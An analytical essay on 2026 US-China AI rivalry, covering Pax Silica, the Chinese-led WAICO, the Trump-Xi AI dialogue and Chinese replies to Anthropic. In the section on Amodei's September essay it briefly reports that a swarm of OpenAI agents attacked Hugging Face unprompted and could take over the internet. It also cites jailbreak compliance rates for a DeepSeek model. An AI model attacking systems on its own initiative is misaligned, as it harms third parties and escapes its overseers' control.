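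The audience for the Chinese replies had also changed. The complaint about "drawing ideological lines" concerns the treatment of China, which a government in Jakarta or Astana may not care much about, while "digital sovereignty" concerns that government's own freedom to choose. The European Commission used a similar idea for the opposite purpose. Its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) says that international cooperation of this kind will contribute to the EU's "tech sovereignty." Both sides told potential members that joining would make them more independent.

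The old phrase was still in use on November 16, when a reporter asked Mao Ning of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs whether an AI supply-chain agreement between the United States and nine countries would affect the coming meeting between Trump and Xi. According to the Chinese press, Mao said China had always regarded AI as the common wealth of humanity, and that nobody should draw lines by ideology in this field or form "closed, exclusive small circles" (封闭排他的小圈子). The question did not mention democracy, so it is hard to explain the summer's vocabulary entirely by the change in American rhetoric. The ministry seems to use the phrase for any American-led group and to add terms that suit the occasion, such as "camp-based confrontation" when Washington was reportedly telling countries to pick a camp.

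### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the Shanghai conference in July 2025. On July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed a treaty establishing it as an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, according to Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and the other founders included Russia, Pakistan, Laos, Kazakhstan and Indonesia. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the ceremony. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* that the number of countries had risen to 38 a month later.

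Chinese officials have said more about WAICO's tasks than about its powers. At the ministry's July 17 briefing, Lin said China would work with others to align "development strategies, governance rules and technical standards." He mentioned no power to inspect AI systems, bind members or penalize them. When a Chinese reporter asked how WAICO would relate to AI governance at the United Nations, Lin answered that China was committed to the UN framework and would follow the purposes of the UN Charter. He did not say what would happen if WAICO and a UN body adopted different rules.

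Zweifel-Keegan, who writes from Washington for IAPP, thinks WAICO "appears to be a response" to Pax Silica. But Li Qiang proposed WAICO five months before Pax Silica existed, so the dates do not support the idea that it began as a response. Competition with Pax Silica may still have affected WAICO's founding and recruitment. *29 Nations Join China-Led World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), from the American business news site PYMNTS, calls WAICO a step by Beijing to "institutionalize its influence" over the rules for new technologies.

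### Is China building a bloc too?

The Chinese reply to this charge is that WAICO takes members from anywhere and does not ask them to give anything up. Kazakhstan is good evidence for this, since it is a founding member of WAICO and also belongs to Pax Silica, where its critical minerals make it valuable. Its president spoke at the Shanghai conference. American officials objected to this kind of dual membership in the leaked letter, while Lin defended every country's right to it. WAICO's members also have different political systems. Indonesia, which holds competitive elections, joined alongside one-party Laos. By the summer of 2026, neither group could accurately be called the democratic or the authoritarian camp.

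Still, China gives up little by keeping membership open. The United States and its partners have most of what other countries want, above all the best chips, so Washington can threaten to withhold it. As the challenger, China gains from every country that joins both groups, because each one weakens the American demand for exclusivity. A government in that position would favor open membership whether or not it believed in the principle.

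An organization can also serve its founder without keeping anybody out. Zweifel-Keegan argues that whoever sets the standards for a new technology tends to win in the long run, and that China is trying to set them through open models, which anyone can download and run. He says a country that builds its services on Chinese models gets cheap and useful AI, but its economy comes to depend on Chinese architecture and hardware. He doubts that such a country will have the autonomy Beijing promises. A better test of WAICO would be whether other members can adopt a rule that China opposes, or drop a standard that favors Chinese companies. WAICO is too new for anyone to have tried.

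American conduct has helped the Chinese argument, however. Zweifel-Keegan cites a Politico report that the Trump administration had abruptly ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its latest models. The order unnerved executives who were trying to sell American AI abroad, though the administration later reversed it. A foreign ministry official choosing between suppliers would reasonably remember the order. Nobody can switch off an open model that a country already runs on its own computers, although the supplier can stop publishing new ones.

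Some Chinese writing also divides the world in two while objecting to the division. In Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond the AI race* (2026), Xiao Qian, who helps lead an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University, describes "two competing visions" of AI. In one, AI is a strategic asset to be controlled through alliances and export restrictions. In the other, which she identifies with China, it is a global public good. Her contrast is milder than Altman's choice between democratic and authoritarian AI, and she calls for Chinese-American cooperation on safety. But it similarly sets two sides against each other, and it presents her own country as the generous one.

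### The US-China dialogue

While the two governments competed for members, Trump and Xi agreed to set up an official dialogue on AI during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Specialists in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum published by Stanford University's DigiChina, were unsure how promising the new channels were. The Chinese Commerce Ministry said the first session took place in September as part of the eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

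Xi then paid a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. He and Trump agreed to hold another round of the dialogue in November and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as calling it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue," using Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese State Council as calling it the "AI Dialogue." The White House said the leaders had agreed on the new term, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs did not adopt the American wording, saying only that it respected it.

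CBS News found no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts told the network that the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the most specific account of the dialogue in a speech in New York on November 10. He said the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command." The dialogue was also meant to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems," according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent warned against illusions about the two countries' differences, but he treated those differences as a reason to talk, which is close to what Chinese officials had been asking for since 2023.

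A week later, the incident channel was still mostly a plan. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that neither government had said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Such a hotline is useful only if each side knows which accidents to report, and a country that fears losing its lead has a reason to report them late.

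Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on November 19, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Xi called for the two countries to deal with AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. Trump said he opposed global rules that could hold AI back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent and Xi had endorsed human control in nearly the same terms, but the governments disagreed about whether anyone else should have a say. China wants the United Nations at the center, a position its Ministry of Foreign Affairs had repeated in September when it welcomed further talks with Washington. The Trump administration will discuss AI risks with Beijing but does not want an international body regulating American companies.

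Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump and Xi were friendly in Shenzhen, with some hand-holding and a brief hug, but left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. In early December it was still unclear whether the November round of the AI dialogue had taken place. Trump and Xi had said in September that they intended to attend each other's summits, and the United States was due to host the G20 later in December.

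## The replies to Anthropic in 2026

No Chinese ministry seems to have answered Amodei's 2024 essay on the entente. When he published another essay on September 12, 2026, the Global Times attacked it the next day, and the Foreign Ministry took a question about it the day after that. Between the two essays, Anthropic had become the AI company Beijing considers most hawkish, according to ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*.

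### Why Anthropic became the main target

ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic banned Chinese-controlled companies from its services in September 2025, labeled China an enemy state in internal documents, and pushed harder than anyone else in Washington to limit Chinese firms' computing power. In January 2026, as the Trump administration was moving to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei compared this to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea," according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes* summarized his long essay of the same month, "The Adolescence of Technology," as arguing that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

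Altman drew the same contrast between democratic and authoritarian AI in 2024, but by September 2026 he was reportedly due to attend the White House state dinner for Xi. Shultz (2026) noted this in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* and added that Amodei had just told CBS News he has "a hawkish position on China."

### Distillation and the Pentagon in February

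On February 23, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of industrial-scale distillation, that is, of training their own AI models on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude. Many Chinese commentators answered with the phrase "the thief crying thief" (贼喊捉贼), because Anthropic had itself trained on text that it took from the internet without permission. They have a point, since Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle accusations that it had pirated half a million books. But Anthropic's conduct has no bearing on whether its accusation is true.

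A column on the Chinese news site Guancha made the more original argument that Anthropic had given open-source AI the best possible advertisement. Anthropic said it had traced suspicious queries to individual researchers at Chinese labs, which the columnist took as proof that a closed AI company can watch and punish its customers. ChinaTalk found this a bit presumptuous, because companies that release open models also sell online access to them and can watch those customers too. The argument does hold for users who run an open model on their own computers.

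Also on February 23, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, summoned Anthropic and demanded that it remove Claude's safeguards so the military could use it without restriction. Anthropic refused to allow its use for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and cut it off from federal contracts, and Hegseth said he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously used only for foreign adversaries such as Huawei. Chinese social media users mostly enjoyed the irony. The business site 36Kr suspected that Anthropic had timed its accusations to win the contract dispute by invoking the Chinese threat, though the only evidence for that is that the accusations and the summons came on the same day.

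The episode gave Chinese critics better evidence against the democratic claim than their own officials had offered. Washington had justified its chip controls partly by arguing that autocracies would use AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it was now punishing Anthropic for refusing to help with both. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese audiences concluded that American talk of democratic AI under Trump is more about competitive advantage than principle. This damages Amodei's position in particular, because he wants democratic governments to hold the most powerful AI but had just found that he couldn't trust the US government with Anthropic's.

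The American and Chinese systems still differ, however. Anthropic refused in public, and more than 550 Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting it. Chinese companies must give user data to the government on request. Many Chinese observers said their country had settled the matter years ago by never letting AI companies pretend to set limits on military use. On a Taiwanese stock forum, one user asked whether DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, would dare to tell the Chinese army what it could not do with his model.

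### The May paper and the Science and Technology Daily

Anthropic published *2028* (2026), its fullest statement on China, on May 14, the same month Trump visited Beijing. *2028* describes two possible futures. In one, the United States tightens chip controls and stops distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. In the other, the United States leaves the loopholes open, Chinese labs catch up, and authoritarian governments shape the rules for AI.

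The paper gives three main reasons for wanting the lead:

- **Repression.** Authoritarian rulers have always needed people to do their surveillance and policing, and AI may remove that limit. Anthropic cites facial recognition and the collection of biometric data in Xinjiang.
- **Military power.** The Chinese army already buys commercial AI, and a government could field a new model's capabilities "in weeks, not years."
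- **Safety.** Companies in a close race feel pressure to skip precautions. Anthropic adds that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of the previous year, and that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests under a common method of attack, against 8 percent for American models.

Anthropic writes that responsibility for the most advanced AI should rest with "democratically elected governments, not authoritarian regimes." This explicitly draws a line by political system, so it fits the Chinese charge much better than the Pax Silica documents do.

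*Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*, published on June 10 in the state-run Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), instead accused Anthropic of belittling Chinese AI to make itself look better, using Washington to weaken competitors, and seeking government help to sell abroad. It cited an analysis that found Anthropic's models two to three times as expensive as comparable OpenAI products and dozens of times as expensive as DeepSeek's. It also pointed to the company's job advertisements for geopolitical analysts at up to $295,000 a year, and suggested the company would do better to cut its prices.

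Some of Anthropic's own text supports these replies. In its preferred future, Chinese AI firms do not compete for customers "outside of a narrow group of autocracies," an outcome that would greatly help Anthropic's sales. But the newspaper introduced its case with the words "Setting aside the merits of these proposals," and did not address Xinjiang, the army or the safety record of Chinese models.

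### How distillation became a dispute between governments

In April, China's Foreign Ministry dismissed American complaints about the theft of AI technology as "utterly groundless," according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026). The dispute grew after Moonshot released a powerful model, Kimi K3, on July 16 and American officials threatened to investigate and sanction Chinese companies. On July 27, China's Ministry of Commerce accused Washington of politicizing technology and stigmatizing Chinese firms in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). The ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that such practices are common among companies in both countries.

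That summer China's industry ministry also warned that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could send users' location and identity data to remote servers without consent. The CCTV-linked account Yuyuan Tantian cited the warning in an August 30 commentary. Yuyuan Tantian (2026) quoted Amodei's hopes of curing disease and ending poverty, described the company's plans for a record stock market listing, and asked how a firm so convinced that it was saving humanity had become a byword for "overreach, surveillance, and hegemony."

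On September 8 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory accusing Chinese companies of malicious distillation. Asked about it the next day, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said she had not read the reports and attributed China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). Two days later a reporter asked her about an Anthropic report on Chinese companies using AI models to gather information. Mao again answered briefly, opposing distortions and smears. Amodei's essay appeared the following day.

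### What Amodei proposed in September

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the website Hugging Face without being told to. He feared that a similar swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA*, reports that in January Amodei had thought a slowdown basically impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless.

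Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company admits outside evaluators and treats them much like employees. Anthropic committed to doing this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible," while taking seriously how hard it is to check that everyone complies. He adds that the steps need not happen strictly in order, and that pacing would preserve "the United States' lead in AI."

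Amodei's essay also asks the US government to protect America's lead by refusing to "sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" and by acting against smuggling and Chinese use of data centers abroad, as quoted by Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Amodei expects such measures to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years."

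That last quotation comes from Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), which was less careful in quoting Amodei's description of China. Amodei wrote that a worldwide slowdown would need Beijing's help, and he called China "the autocratic country with by far the most advanced AI capabilities." The full wording is in ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story. The Global Times left out "autocratic" and reported only that he described China as having "by far the most advanced AI capabilities."

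Amodei was ranking China first among autocracies. The shortened version suggests that he ranked it first in the world, which would contradict his plan to widen an American lead. It also omits the word "autocratic," the best evidence in the sentence that he sorts countries by political system. The newspaper may have shortened the sentence to make it more flattering to China or to avoid printing an insult.

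### Three Chinese replies

The Foreign Ministry's answer was mild. On September 14, Guo Jiakun said that all parties should promote open and inclusive AI, and that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. He did not mention Amodei or Anthropic in the remarks reported in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The Associated Press first wrote that Beijing had hit back, then changed the verb to "bristles" in *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026). Both are strong words for what Guo said. Xi was to visit Washington later that month, so the ministry had good reason to avoid a quarrel.

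The Commerce Ministry's charge of "technological hegemony" was much harsher, but it was a response to the distillation advisory, not the essay. Stan reports that the ministry called the essay further proof of American hegemony, in remarks that the Global Times carried on September 14. But the ministry had used almost the same words on September 9, three days before the essay appeared, when asked about the advisory. The full statement is the ministry's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), and Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported it the same day. ABC News also connects the ministry's remarks to the advisory. The Global Times most likely repeated them as background, so Stan's complaint that the ministry treated a personal blog post as White House policy seems mistaken.

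The statement was still partly about Anthropic. It accused Washington of tying "the interests of certain companies and capital to national security" and complained that some American AI companies put broad geographic restrictions in their user agreements, which fits Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled companies.

China's Ministry of Commerce repeated its two claims from July, that the American allegations about distillation had no basis and that distillation was normal. These claims are compatible if the ministry meant to defend the technique while denying the specific offense. The ministry added that American companies had distilled Chinese models extensively. But Chinese companies publish open models for others to use, while Anthropic alleges that Chinese labs opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around its restrictions. The ministry's statement did not address those accounts.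 Anthropic also cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that described distillation of American models as a "back door" on which Chinese labs depend.

The harshest reply to the essay was a Global Times commentary of September 13, which the Beijing Daily (北京日报) reposted as *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026). The title accuses America's "tech right" of serving up a Cold War script, although Trump had called Anthropic radical left seven months earlier. According to the commentary, the plan is to cut China off first to widen the gap, then offer conditional talks on slowing down together. It lists three measures of containment: the ban on chips and chipmaking equipment, the campaign against distillation, and protection against the theft of model weights.

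The third objection is odd, since any company would try to stop thieves. The commentary also accuses Amodei of wanting to exclude China from global AI governance, as quoted in The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026), although the last step of his plan is to coordinate with governments like China's. The commentary places the essay in the same tradition as Pax Silica. Both are concerned with controlling the chip supply, but only Amodei's essay puts democracies at the center.

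None of these replies used the phrase about ideological lines, even though Amodei's essay gave Chinese critics a better opportunity to use it than any American policy of 2026 did.

### The commercial motive

Chinese experts preferred to say that Amodei was protecting his business. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told the Global Times that cheap Chinese open-source models threatened Anthropic. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, thought that describing AI as decisive for national security turns an ordinary technology company into "strategic infrastructure" and raises its valuation. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), telecom analyst Ma Jihua said that companies in the lead "want others to slow down while they keep running."

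Americans made similar points. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei about the dangers of a commercial race but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf objected to letting the industry regulate itself.

Anthropic stands to gain from weaker Chinese competitors, which is a good reason to check Amodei's claims with people who have no financial stake in them. But commercial interest cannot explain everything the company did. It turned away Chinese-controlled customers and lost federal contracts by refusing the Pentagon. Amodei had also argued for a democratic lead since 2024, before DeepSeek's success made Chinese competition an obvious problem. Even if he were entirely self-interested, AI could still make repression easier.

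Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing on AI, responded to the May paper in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He shares the concern about surveillance, but considers it "a big leap" to go from China keeping pace in AI to authoritarian repression spreading around the world. He also rejects the choice between two futures, because American and Chinese AI are already mixed. For example, the American company Perplexity offers its subscribers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

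Ding's main objection is to the timeline. Amodei had predicted in January 2025 that transformative AI would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and the new paper said 2028. Ding argues that a country can match the best models and still adopt them slowly, since militaries took decades to absorb electricity and Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. One reader replied that Ding was too dismissive of AI improving itself. AI progress since May supports the reader on how quickly capabilities can grow. It doesn't settle how quickly they can be adopted, and Anthropic still needs better evidence for its claim that armies could field new capabilities within weeks.

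### Can Washington restrict China and ask for its help?

Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, told the Global Times that Amodei contradicts himself by admitting that a global slowdown needs China while trying to hold China back. Anthropic had answered this in May, arguing that a large lead makes talks more productive because it gives Washington leverage, while a close race makes both sides reluctant to slow down. Rivals can negotiate while restricting trade, as the United States and the Soviet Union did throughout the Cold War. But those two countries signed their first treaty limiting strategic weapons in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up, so their example is poor support for the idea that talks go best when one side is far ahead.

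Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society put the practical problem better in the interview carried by ABC News. If the United States wants help with safety while restricting China's access to computing power, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Chips are the most obvious thing to offer China in return for slowing down, and Amodei has ruled that out. He has also said he wants to use the next few years to widen the gap, so a Chinese official would reasonably see a joint slowdown as a way to fall further behind.

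Ding adds that chips might one day help verify that a country is keeping an agreement, but that chip controls make this kind of cooperation harder. He accepts that the controls may be justified despite this drawback, but wants Anthropic to acknowledge it. He is also unconvinced that a large American lead is safer, citing a formal model by Armstrong and colleagues in which extra competitors increase the danger at low levels of capability but reduce it at higher ones.

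*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes Amodei for ignoring the "security dilemma," in which each country's defensive steps look aggressive to the other. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants, but agrees with him that America cannot simply stop while China continues.

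A modest answer to Lee's question is that the two governments can report accidents to each other and compare testing methods without trading any chips. Less than two weeks after the essay, they agreed to set up an incident channel. A verified limit on the pace of development is much more ambitious, and Amodei has not explained why China would accept one on his terms.

Some Western critics, such as Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, feared instead that the essay would help Beijing. The result depends on which parts a government adopts. Slowing American companies without the chip controls would help China catch up, and imposing the controls without a global agreement would be the containment that the Global Times described. Trump rejected the slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins." Chinese experts quoted by Qi nevertheless argued that the slowdown camp and its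 opponents both aimed to contain China. This overlooks their disagreement over chip exports, since in January Trump was easing the ban that Amodei wanted to keep.

### Chinese readers who shared the worry

Xinzhi Observatory, another column on Guancha, took Amodei's concerns seriously. During the Pentagon dispute, it argued that his basic fear is of powerful AI in anyone's hands, and that he "draws red lines in both directions," against Chinese companies and the American military. It still faulted Anthropic for joining in America's technological rivalry with China. Its account explains his behavior better than the commercial theory does, and ChinaTalk singled it out as more nuanced than the rest.

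Even the harshest replies conceded some of the danger, so the two sides agreed more about the technology than their language suggested. Liu told the Global Times that people should take the long-term risks seriously. The commentary about a Cold War script called loss of control a problem for all humanity and argued that cutting China out of the AI supply chain would make the problem worse. ABC News noted that the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI risks.

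Amodei returned to the subject in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which is mostly about American legislation, including outside testing and speed limits on AI that improves itself. He welcomed the new incident hotline with China, but insisted on "holding the line on export controls" and wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." He therefore remains open to the same Chinese objections as in September, and the sequel offers Beijing no new reason to slow down.
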